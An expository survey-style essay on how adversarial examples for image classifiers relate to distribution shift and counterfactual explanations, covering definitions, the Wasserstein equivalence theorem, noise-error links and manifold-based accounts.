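# Plausibility constraints on adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and whether these count as distribution shifts

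## What distribution shifts, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "refuse". Developers train it on examples whose labels they already know, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. The trained classifier usually works well on new inputs that resemble the old ones. Several separate fields study what happens when the inputs change. Work on distribution shift deals with data that, as a whole, differ from the training data. Work on adversarial examples deals with very small changes that someone has searched for to make the model fail. Work on counterfactual explanations deals with hypothetical changes, described to a person who wants to know what would have altered a decision. These fields share much of their mathematics,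 but researchers disagree about how much else they share.

A car's classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, but three different changes could each make it output "speed limit" instead. An attacker could add a pattern that changes the pixels too slightly for a passer-by to notice. Fog could settle over the junction before the camera takes another picture, changing nearly all the pixels without anyone having chosen the change. In both cases, the correct label is still "stop sign". A road crew could also replace the stop sign with a speed-limit sign, which would make "speed limit" the correct label.

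### Distribution shift

A probability distribution over inputs and labels, p(x, y), gives the chance that an input x and a label y occur together. The training distribution is the one that the developers' examples were drawn from, and the deployment distribution is the one that the model's inputs are drawn from in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines a distribution shift as any difference between the distributions of training and test data. This definition sets no conditions on the cause or size of the difference. Because it compares distributions rather than individual inputs, a single strange photograph is not a shift, but a steady supply of them is.

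The joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. In covariate shift ("covariate" means an input variable), p(x) changes while p(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the animals in them are labelled the same way. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a pneumonia detector developed with chest X-rays taken in summer and then used on patients in winter, when the disease is more common but looks the same on an X-ray. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, people in different parts of the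 United States use different words for the same soft drink.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the formulas allow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives much the same definitions, but its example of label shift is the arrival of a new class, which is a more drastic change than known classes becoming more or less common. Its examples of covariate shift are the standard ones: a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, or more rain and fog than the designers anticipated. The foggy stop sign is also a covariate shift if fog was rare or absent in the training photographs.

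The remedy depends on the kind of shift. The classical correction for covariate shift, described in *Dive into Deep Learning*, multiplies each training example's contribution to the error by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. If light fog is twice as common on the road as in the training set, each lightly fogged photograph counts double. The method fails where the training probability is zero, because the weight would have to be infinite. For example, if the training set contains only clear photographs, there are no foggy ones to reweight.

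### Adversarial examples

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition. Start with an input x whose correct class is c\*. An attack looks for a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

- the class to which the model gives the highest probability on x + δ is not c\*;
- the length of δ is at most ε (epsilon), a limit fixed in advance.

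The inputs that satisfy the second condition form the perturbation ball around x. Its shape depends on how one measures length. It is an ordinary ball under the Euclidean norm (L2) and a cube under the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any single pixel value.

An attacker with access to the model usually finds δ by following gradients. The attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the model's error, moves every value a little in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the ball, and repeats. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, allowed ten such steps of 2/255 within an ε of 8/255 when they generated training attacks on small images. They tested the finished models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18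 (a common image network) correctly labelled 91.67% of clean test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, was 39.15% at an ε of 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues point out that such a figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed.

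A screen stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If every value moves by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Salvatore and colleagues calculate that two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible images have an expected squared distance of 3072/6 = 512, which puts them about 22.6 apart, roughly 13 times the length of the largest permitted change. Random points in the cube look like television static, so 22.6 reflects the size of the space, not the distance between two photographs. If the stop-sign photograph were the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a fog that lightened every value by 50 levels would move it by almost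 11, far outside the ball.

The phrase "correct class" is ambiguous. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) list three definitions of an adversarial example x′ made by perturbing an input x, where f is the classifier and c gives the true label, such as the one a competent human judge would assign. The first requires only that the prediction change, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The second requires that the classifier be wrong about the new input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The third requires that the new prediction differ from the original input's true label, f(x′) ≠ c(x). Ignoring the size of the change, the replaced stop sign meets the first and third definitions but not the second, because the classifier's new answer, "speed limit", is the new picture's true label. When the classifier was right about the original input and the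 change is too small to alter the true label, all three definitions agree, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that this nearly always holds in practice.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether an original input counts as adversarial if the model misclassifies it but correctly classifies a neighbour in the ball. It is also unclear what the true label is for some inputs. People would not agree on one for a square of static or a picture halfway between two road signs, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume that every possible input has exactly one, which is convenient for proofs. Missing labels are also a problem for defining covariate shift, which requires the labelling to stay the same, because that requirement has no clear meaning for inputs without a label.

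### What "imperceptible" assumes

Most definitions add that the perturbation is imperceptible to people. However, ε limits the size of the change in pixel values, which only loosely corresponds to how noticeable the change is.

Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs and asked whether each had been tampered with. Participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255 but detected over 80% of those at 8/255, the most common limit in research on small images. The conditions favoured detection, because participants had seen sample perturbations first and each bird appeared in a clean version and at four strengths. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that take both images and text, reports a similar task with a different attack. At the same nominal limit of 8/255, people who knew to look for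 perturbations picked out only 27.4% of the altered images.

A further test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* kept the perturbation limit at 16 and varied the attack. All 40 images were perturbed and each of the ten participants had to flag 20, so the average had to be 50%. Participants flagged 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from the least visible one. These figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how often people would notice them unprompted. The ranking still shows that visibility depends on a perturbation's pattern as well as its size.

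Some recent papers no longer call small perturbations "imperceptible". *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, avoids the word because an L-infinity limit alone does not measure how distorted an image is. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its 8/255 perturbations as small but does not claim they are invisible. On a learned measure of visual difference, they scored 0.067, against 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. *SCOOTER* (2025) also drops the distance limit. It covers "unrestricted" adversarial examples, for which human annotators must give the altered image the same label as the original and must not recognise it as altered. This criterion is closer to what people meant by "imperceptible", but checking it requires a survey.

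### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the values that some variables would have needed for a model's output to be different, with everything else held constant. Ideally, it changes the values as little as possible. For example, a bank that refuses a loan based on a model's output might tell the applicant, who earns £30,000 a year, that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using these to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, without describing how the model works internally.

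To compute one, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model f fixed and search over inputs x′ for a solution to

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, y′ is the output she wants, and d is a distance. The first term penalises an x′ whose output is far from y′, and the second penalises an x′ that is far from x. In practice, one chooses an initial λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and solves again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Different random starting points lead to different solutions. The best solution becomes the explanation, and the others can serve as alternatives, which may be more useful to an applicant who cannot raise her income.

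They suggest that d be the sum of the absolute changes in each feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of people in the data from the median. Suppose the MAD in the bank's records is £10,000 for income and two years for time at the current address. Then a £15,000 raise adds 1.5 to d, and so do three more years at the same address. Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short, whereas minimising squared distances spreads small changes over all of them.

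A counterfactual explanation describes the model, which may rely on irrelevant features. If a lender's model favored Capricorns, a correct counterfactual for a rejected Leo would change her birthday. This would be true of the model, but it wouldn't tell her how to become more creditworthy.

### The data manifold and plausibility

The objective does not require x′ to be possible. Wachter and colleagues found this in 2017 with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. They searched for the smallest change, measured by unscaled squared distance, that would bring each student's prediction to the average. The search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that ordinarily stops at 4.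 Scaling each feature by its spread lowered that figure to 2.9 and shifted most of the change to the exam score, but race was still fractional wherever they left it unconstrained. Later methods add explicit constraints to deal with the impossible values that a better distance does not remove.

The missing property is plausibility, which means that the changed input could occur in the domain. Plausibility is weaker than actionability, which requires that the person concerned could make the change. For example, changing an applicant's age to be ten years younger is plausible but not actionable, because applicants can't make themselves younger.

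For images, researchers usually discuss plausibility in terms of the data manifold, the thin region that natural photographs occupy among all possible images. Inputs inside this region are on-manifold, and the rest are off-manifold. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and nearly all combinations of them look like static. Only a limited number of changes keep a photograph inside the region, such as rotating a sign, shifting the camera or dimming the light. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 independent directions by one method and about 10 by another. Researchers have only samples from the manifold, so every plausibility test relies on an estimate, usually of how close the input lies to real data.

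### Where views part

The foggy sign and the replaced sign are both pictures that a camera could take. Researchers disagree about whether the faintly patterned one belongs with them, and about whether it counts as a distribution shift. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies adversarial images as covariate shift, along with blur, noise and data from later years. In its experiments, a small network had an accuracy of 98.68% on the original handwritten digits, 92.07% when half of the digits were corrupted, and 50.06% when half were adversarial. The classification follows from the formula for covariate shift, since the inputs change and the labelling does not. Other researchers place perturbed inputs outside the natural data, where the training distribution provides little or no information. Still others attribute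 the errors to patterns in the training distribution itself. It is also unclear how much it matters that an attacker fits the perturbation to one particular model, while fog forms independently of any model.

Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations both come from a search for a nearby input with a different output. One can treat them as a single mathematical object with two uses, or distinguish them by the true label, the purpose or the requirement of plausibility. Whether to require plausibility is itself disputed. An applicant has no use for advice to take on a combination of traits that no person could have. But an engineer who wants to know why the car misread the sign may care a great deal that a faint pattern can flip the answer, even if no road would ever produce that pattern. A method that allows only realistic changes might never show it to her. Requiring plausibility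 can therefore conflict with faithfulness, which means showing what the model has learned, whether realistic or not.

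## The view that adversarial perturbations are worst-case distribution shifts

An attacker who perturbs every photograph a classifier receives changes the distribution of its inputs. Some researchers conclude that adversarial perturbations are distribution shifts like any other, except that the attacker picks the most damaging shift within a limit. A theorem supports this view, as does evidence that a model's errors on images with ordinary random noise are correlated with its errors close to clean images.

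### From moved inputs to a moved distribution

Training and testing both use a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. In the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. Adversarial risk is the average loss when an attacker replaces each input x with the worst point x̃ in its perturbation ball and leaves the label y alone:

R(ε) = average over (x, y) of [ max of loss(x̃, y) over all x̃ within ε of x ]

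In the distributional version, the attacker picks a whole new distribution close to the old one, rather than moving inputs one at a time. Closeness is usually measured by a Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, a transport plan lists where each grain in the first pile must go to form the second. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance the grains travel under the plan that minimizes this average. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, written W∞, is the longest distance any grain travels under the plan that minimizes this maximum. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains informally that a distribution is within ε of another in W∞ if one can produce it by moving each point of the other by at most ε.

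*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) states the theorem that connects the two attackers.

1. Fix the model. For each input x with label y, let T(x, y) be the point in the perturbation ball where the loss is highest.
2. Apply T to all the data and keep the labels. The moved data have a new distribution, and the model's average loss on it is exactly R(ε).
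3. T is itself a transport plan from the old distribution to the new one, and it moves no point further than ε. The new distribution is therefore within W∞ distance ε of the old one, so the worst distribution in that set is at least as bad as R(ε).
4. Now take any distribution in the set. Some plan produces it by moving each point at most ε, which leaves every moved point inside the ball around its starting place. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the ball, so the average loss cannot exceed R(ε).

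Steps 3 and 4 bound the same quantity from both sides, which gives

R(ε) = max of the average loss on D′, over all distributions D′ with W∞(D, D′) ≤ ε

where D is the original distribution. Adversarial risk is the worst risk over a set of distribution shifts.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a full proof and stated the conditions. The inputs must live in a separable Hilbert space, which covers lists of pixel values with Euclidean distance. The labels must be discrete, and the loss must be non-negative and measurable, so that its average is well defined. The attacker must also respect the limit within each class separately, which rules out relabelling stop signs as speed-limit signs. Some of this care is needed because the maximum in the first formula can fail to be measurable even when the loss is. Pydi and Jog avoid the problem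 by letting the attacker move points at random according to a well-behaved rule. In a later paper, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), they observe that the many definitions of adversarial risk in the literature differ subtly and are not all rigorous.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two equally common classes of points lie in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between their means, at a distance of 2 from each. It misclassifies the 2.3% of points that lie more than two standard deviations from their class mean in the direction of the boundary.

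An attacker then moves every point a distance of 1 towards the other class. The means are now 1 from the boundary, and the error rate is 15.9%. A move of length 1 can bring a point at most 1 closer to the boundary, so no other distribution in the set produces a higher error rate.

Suppose instead that each point moves a distance of 1 in its own random direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so a typical point moves only 1/√3072, or 0.018, towards or away from the boundary. The error rate rises from 2.275% to 2.277%. Both shifted distributions lie within W∞ distance 1 of the original, but only the first changes the error rate much.

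The damaging perturbation can also be tiny in each coordinate. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that the worst perturbation of a linear classifier's input lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε times a norm of the classifier's weights. When ε limits the change to each input value, that norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 input values, changing each by 0.018, less than 2% of its standard deviation, can move a point the full distance of 1.

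No classifier could do better than the 15.9% error here, because after the attack the data consist of two Gaussians whose means are 2 apart, and even the best possible classifier errs at that rate on them. Pydi and Jog proved more generally in 2022 that the lowest achievable adversarial risk can be expressed in terms of the best possible error on a pair of shifted class distributions. If the limit rises to 2, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and no classifier can do better than guess. One advantage of thinking in distributions is that it separates errors a better model could avoid from errors no model could.

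The example also complicates the description of these shifts as covariate shifts. Before the attack, a point at distance 1 from the boundary has a 98% probability of belonging to the class on its side. Afterwards, the probability at the same place is only 88%, because more points from the other class have moved there. Each point keeps its label when it moves, but p(y|x) changes. The attack leaves p(y) fixed and changes p(x|y). The shift is also a covariate shift when the classes are so far apart that no permitted move can mix them, which is what people usually assume about photographs and small pixel changes.

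### How far the equality extends

The equality holds only for W∞. For any finite order p, Staib and Jegelka showed that the distributional attacker is at least as strong as one who perturbs each input separately, because the limit applies to an average. The attacker can leave robust inputs unchanged and move vulnerable ones further. In the Gaussian example, suppose the average move can be at most 1, with no limit on any single move. The attacker does best by moving the points nearest the boundary just across it and leaving the rest in place. This raises the error rate to about 68%, compared with 15.9% under W∞.

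As expected, when Staib and Jegelka trained small networks on handwritten digits in 2017, the sizes of the individual perturbations clustered around the common limit as p increased. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, from around the same time, replaces the hard limit with a penalty that grows with the distance moved, and proves that the resulting training method gives moderate robustness for smooth losses.

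The distributional form also lets results about attacks carry over to other problems. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies it to tampering with training data. If someone has moved each training example by at most ε, the clean distribution is within W∞ distance ε of the tampered one, because W∞ is symmetric. Adversarial training on the tampered data therefore minimises an upper bound on the error on clean data.

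More recently, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) used adversarial risk to bound the risk under a shift that no attacker designed:

risk after the shift ≤ adversarial risk + μ/R

Here μ is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and R is the largest change the adversarial risk allows for. If points move by at most μ on average, at most a fraction μ/R of them can move further than R, and the adversarial risk covers the rest.

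This guarantee does apply to ordinary shifts, but it is useful only for small ones. The fog on the CIFAR-sized stop sign moved the picture by almost 11. If such fog covered every picture, μ/R would be more than 6, even with R at 1.74, the longest change that a limit of 8/255 permits. The bound would then tell us nothing, because a probability is never above 1 anyway.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

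The theorem follows from the definitions, so it would hold even if real models behaved differently under attack and under ordinary shifts. Evidence that the two behaviors are related has to come from experiments. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that anyone who knew how often image models fail in random noise should have expected adversarial examples.

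Their argument starts with a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value of an image, and suppose the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong (μ here is an error rate, not a distance). Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of σ. The distance to the boundary is therefore

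d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so noise of 0.1 per value puts the boundary 0.23 away.

The noise itself is much longer, typically σ√n for an image with n values. Ford and colleagues calculate this as 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is about 39. If random noise of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, this implies that another error lies about 170 times closer to the image. The geometry is the same as in the example with two Gaussian classes, where nearly all of a random move's length was in directions that did not affect the classification.

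In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested how closely the formula fits neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model had a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, on noisy images or adversarially, as well as networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

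The fit can be rough. In one case, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. Based on that rate, the predicted distance to a poodle error was 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues allowed the attack to produce any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

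Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to a set of errors of any shape, not just one with a flat boundary. If a model gets a fraction μ of noisy images wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from the typical noisy image as this limit allows. To keep them at least 0.5 away when σ is 0.1, a model would have to fail on fewer than three noisy images in ten million. In 2019, a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

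The inequality applies to noisy images, but most work on adversarial examples starts from clean ones. A model could make many errors on noisy images and have none near clean photographs. For clean images, the link depends on the decision boundary being roughly flat, which has to be tested empirically and does not always hold. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations but was no more accurate on noisy images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast.

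Other results in the paper support the link. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that others had already shown not to work, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either. Since accuracy in noise is much easier to measure than accuracy under the strongest possible attack, they recommended it as a check on new defences.

They also came across a small change that hurt accuracy, though no one had searched for it. A network trained on noisy images classified 57% of heavily noisy ImageNet pictures correctly when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% in the published version of the same test, whose makers had saved the pictures as compressed files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

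These networks are old, but ordinary training still leaves errors close to the original images. In 2025, Redgrave and Czajka tested a ResNet-18 trained this way, and it classified no images correctly when adversarial perturbations were limited to 8/255. This result does not show whether the formula still predicts where the errors are.

### A shared cause

The view also offers an explanation for both kinds of error. Models trained to be accurate pick up whatever predicts the label in the training data, including superficial patterns that people would ignore or can't see. By 2019, researchers had trained image models on photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. The filtered pictures looked plain grey to people, but the models still labelled half of ImageNet correctly. A model that relies on such patterns will fail when they change, whatever the cause. Fog, compression and a new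 camera each disrupt some of them, while an attacker looks for the disruption that does the most harm.

On this account, adversarial examples need no separate theory. The proposal by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that attacks exploit predictive but fragile patterns is a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted. If a model fails under some shifts, a search will find errors, and researchers who study only small pixel changes examine a narrow sample of the ways in which models are fragile. A defence against those changes may lead the model to rely on different superficial patterns, which would explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on foggy images.

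The argument is persuasive about priorities but less complete as an explanation. Although it accounts for errors under many kinds of change, "superficial patterns" covers almost anything a model might use wrongly, and the argument alone does not predict the size of the smallest damaging change. Ford and colleagues' formula does predict this, at least where the boundary is nearly flat.

### Whether an attack is the right kind of thing

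The theorem concerns a rule that perturbs every input, and the quantity it describes is an average over all inputs. The most obvious objection, that a single adversarial example is not a distribution, is correct but does not apply to the theorem.

Pydi and Jog (2019) distinguish an attacker who perturbs data points from one who perturbs the distribution, and they note that the two remain different even when the risks are equal. The second attacker chooses only the distribution of the final data, not which original input becomes which perturbed input. So a policy of attacking every input produces a distribution shift, but an adversarial example can only loosely be called one.

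A more serious objection is that the shift depends on the model. Fog is the same whichever model is used, but step 1 of the proof fixes a model before specifying where each point goes. Suppose the two Gaussian classes differ equally in two coordinates, with means at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). One classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate and another uses only the second, and each errs 2.3% of the time. An attacker who moves every point by 1 to hurt the first classifier raises its error rate to 15.9% and leaves the other at 2.3%. No fixed set of perturbed images can therefore represent the adversarial shift for all models the way a set of foggy photographs can represent fog. The worst shift also changes whenever developers retrain the model.

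An adversarial perturbation still counts as a distribution shift, since the definition sets no condition on the cause. Shifts that depend on a model also occur without anyone perturbing pixels. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, discuss performative prediction, in which a model's outputs change the behaviour of the people it makes predictions about. Borrowers who learn how a credit model works may make small financial transactions to raise their scores, and that model has then caused their data to differ from the training data. Freiesleben and Grote also point out that attacks often transfer from one model to another, so the dependence on a particular model is weaker in practice than in the two-coordinate example.

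The objection does show that the usual remedies for distribution shift do not apply to adversarial perturbations. Reweighting training examples requires a deployment distribution that stays fixed while developers adjust the model to it. Against an attacker who responds to each new model, developers have to find the model that minimizes the maximum loss over possible shifts, which is what adversarial training attempts.

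### Which shifts to expect

The W∞ ball contains every distribution within ε, regardless of how likely each is to occur. In the worked example, it contained both a harmless random shift and the one that raised the error rate sevenfold. It also leaves out many common changes. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a chest X-ray. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, which could easily have happened, the image would have been far from the original in pixel distance.

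Other researchers start from observed variation instead of a distance. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), treats robustness to perturbations and robustness to distribution shifts in separate parts. In the part on shifts, he trains models on data from a family of real distributions, such as medical images, and tests them on distributions not seen in training.

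Freiesleben and Grote offer a definition that fits both approaches and makes clear where they differ. To call something robust, one has to specify four things:

- the target, which should stay stable;
- the modifier, whose changes might upset it;
- the domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that count;
- the tolerance, meaning how much the target may change.

The target is robust if no change to the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. For both attacks and fog, the target is usually the model's performance in deployment and the modifier is the deployment distribution. Freiesleben and Grote accordingly describe attacks as adversarial distribution shifts. Attacks and natural shifts differ in their domain, which may be a W∞ ball for attacks and images from other hospitals' X-ray machines for natural shifts. With a tolerance of five percentage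 points, the Gaussian classifier is robust over a W∞ ball of radius 0.5 but not over one of radius 1. Neither result determines how it would perform on a shift outside the ball.

Their definition is also counterfactual, because it counts a model as robust if its performance would stay stable under the changes in the domain, whether or not anyone ever makes them. That partly answers the complaint that a ball does not describe what actually occurs, since engineers routinely want to know what would happen in conditions they hope to avoid. The definition does not settle which conditions belong in the domain.

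Vandenburgh thinks the domain should depend on where people use the model. In his view, a user can know that an output is correct only if it could not easily have been wrong. He compares attacks to a well-known philosophical case in which a driver passes through an area full of façades that look exactly like barns. The driver happens to look at a real barn and correctly believes it is one, but doesn't know it, because the driver could easily have been looking at a façade. In an area without façades, people can know that they are looking at a barn, even though someone could have built façades there.

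Vandenburgh argues that the same applies to a classifier, and that trust in its outputs should depend on whether attacks are likely where it operates, not on whether they are possible. Frequent attacks change the deployment distribution and undermine trust even in the outputs for unaltered inputs. In the Gaussian example, attacks on one input in a thousand would raise the overall error rate from 2.28% to 2.29%, while attacks on half of the inputs would raise it to 9.1%.

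The worst case is therefore more relevant in some settings than in others. The maximum over the ball is a very pessimistic estimate of how a model will do when the weather changes, because those changes aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses. A capable attacker does choose inputs that way, and Freiesleben and Grote note that attacks can work even when the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. If such attackers are common, the maximum is a reasonable estimate of what the model will face. Developers can respond by making the model robust, but Vandenburgh points out that they can also keep attackers away from its inputs. A hospital may be able to secure its X-ray images, but a social network trying to detect automated accounts can't keep attackers away from the posts, because the people running those accounts write them.

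## The view that perturbed inputs lie outside the natural data

In the Gaussian example, the attacker moved points to places where ordinary points also occur, but less often. Some researchers make a stronger claim about images, that adversarial perturbations move them to places where natural images do not occur at all. If so, the training data contain no information about how to classify perturbed images, and a classifier's outputs on them are by-products of how it learned to label natural ones. Reweighting the training data would also fail, because the data would contain no perturbed images to give more weight to, just as a training set without fog contains no foggy images.

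### Pockets, tilts and dimples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", suggested something like this view. It described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, and compared them to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from a line is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, even though there is one near virtually every test image.

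The pocket view predicts that random noise should reduce accuracy far less than a perturbation found by search, and experiments in 2013 confirmed this. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Ford and colleagues later showed that a flat decision boundary predicts the same contrast, so the result does not specifically support the existence of pockets.

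Szegedy and colleagues also reported a result that is harder to reconcile with isolated pockets. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made perturbations for one network, and enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. If the pockets were scattered at random in each network, they would not overlap this much.

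Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the analogy does not explain why training a network would produce such errors. They described a classifier that is supposed to recognise positive numbers but accepts positive irrationals and negative rationals. It is right about almost every number, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to each one. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the cause is the high non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

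Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts towards the data. Suppose all natural images lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and their class depends on which side of zero they fall. A vertical boundary through zero classifies them all correctly, but so does an almost horizontal one, such as x₁ + 10x₂ = 0, because it crosses the axis at the same point. The image at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the vertical boundary but only about 0.1 from the tilted one, and the shortest path to the tilted one is almost straight down. Natural images in this example do not vary vertically, so training on them does not correct the tilt. This account predicts that adversarial perturbations point in directions where natural images vary little.

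In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that a network's decision boundary runs close to the data nearly everywhere, and picture it as a thin sheet of metal. Early in training, the sheet moves to the data manifold. Later training makes shallow dimples in the sheet, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The network's confidence must change steeply across this narrow gap, and a tiny step perpendicular to the manifold is enough to flip the label.

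If the model is right, perturbations should be roughly perpendicular to the manifold and look like noise rather than like the target class. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold should need a much larger change. Adversarial training should deepen the dimples, which lengthens the perpendicular route and gives perturbations a larger component along the manifold. That would explain why attacks on robust networks produce images that partly resemble the target class.

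Shamir and colleagues saw both phases of training in two- and three-dimensional simulations, but the evidence from real images was less clear. In a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, although it was already small before training began.

### Which way the perturbations point

To test the predictions about direction, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Changing one number in the code at a time and rebuilding the image gives an estimate of the directions in which a natural image can vary. They measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay along those directions. In a separate experiment, they forced the attack to stay on the estimated manifold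 and recorded how much larger the perturbations had to be.

| Dataset | Values per image | Length of code | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random perturbation | The same, adversarial perturbation | Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

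The perturbations were mostly perpendicular to the estimated manifold. An attack restricted to perpendicular directions had to move the image only 1% to 3% further than an unrestricted one. But random perturbations are mostly perpendicular too, because most directions are. The attacks' perturbations were more perpendicular than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. The extra distance, shown in the last column, adds little independent evidence. If a network is roughly linear near an image, this distance should match the adversarial ratio in the column before it, and it nearly does. These results are good evidence that perturbations leave the estimated manifold, but weak evidence that network outputs change especially steeply perpendicular to it.

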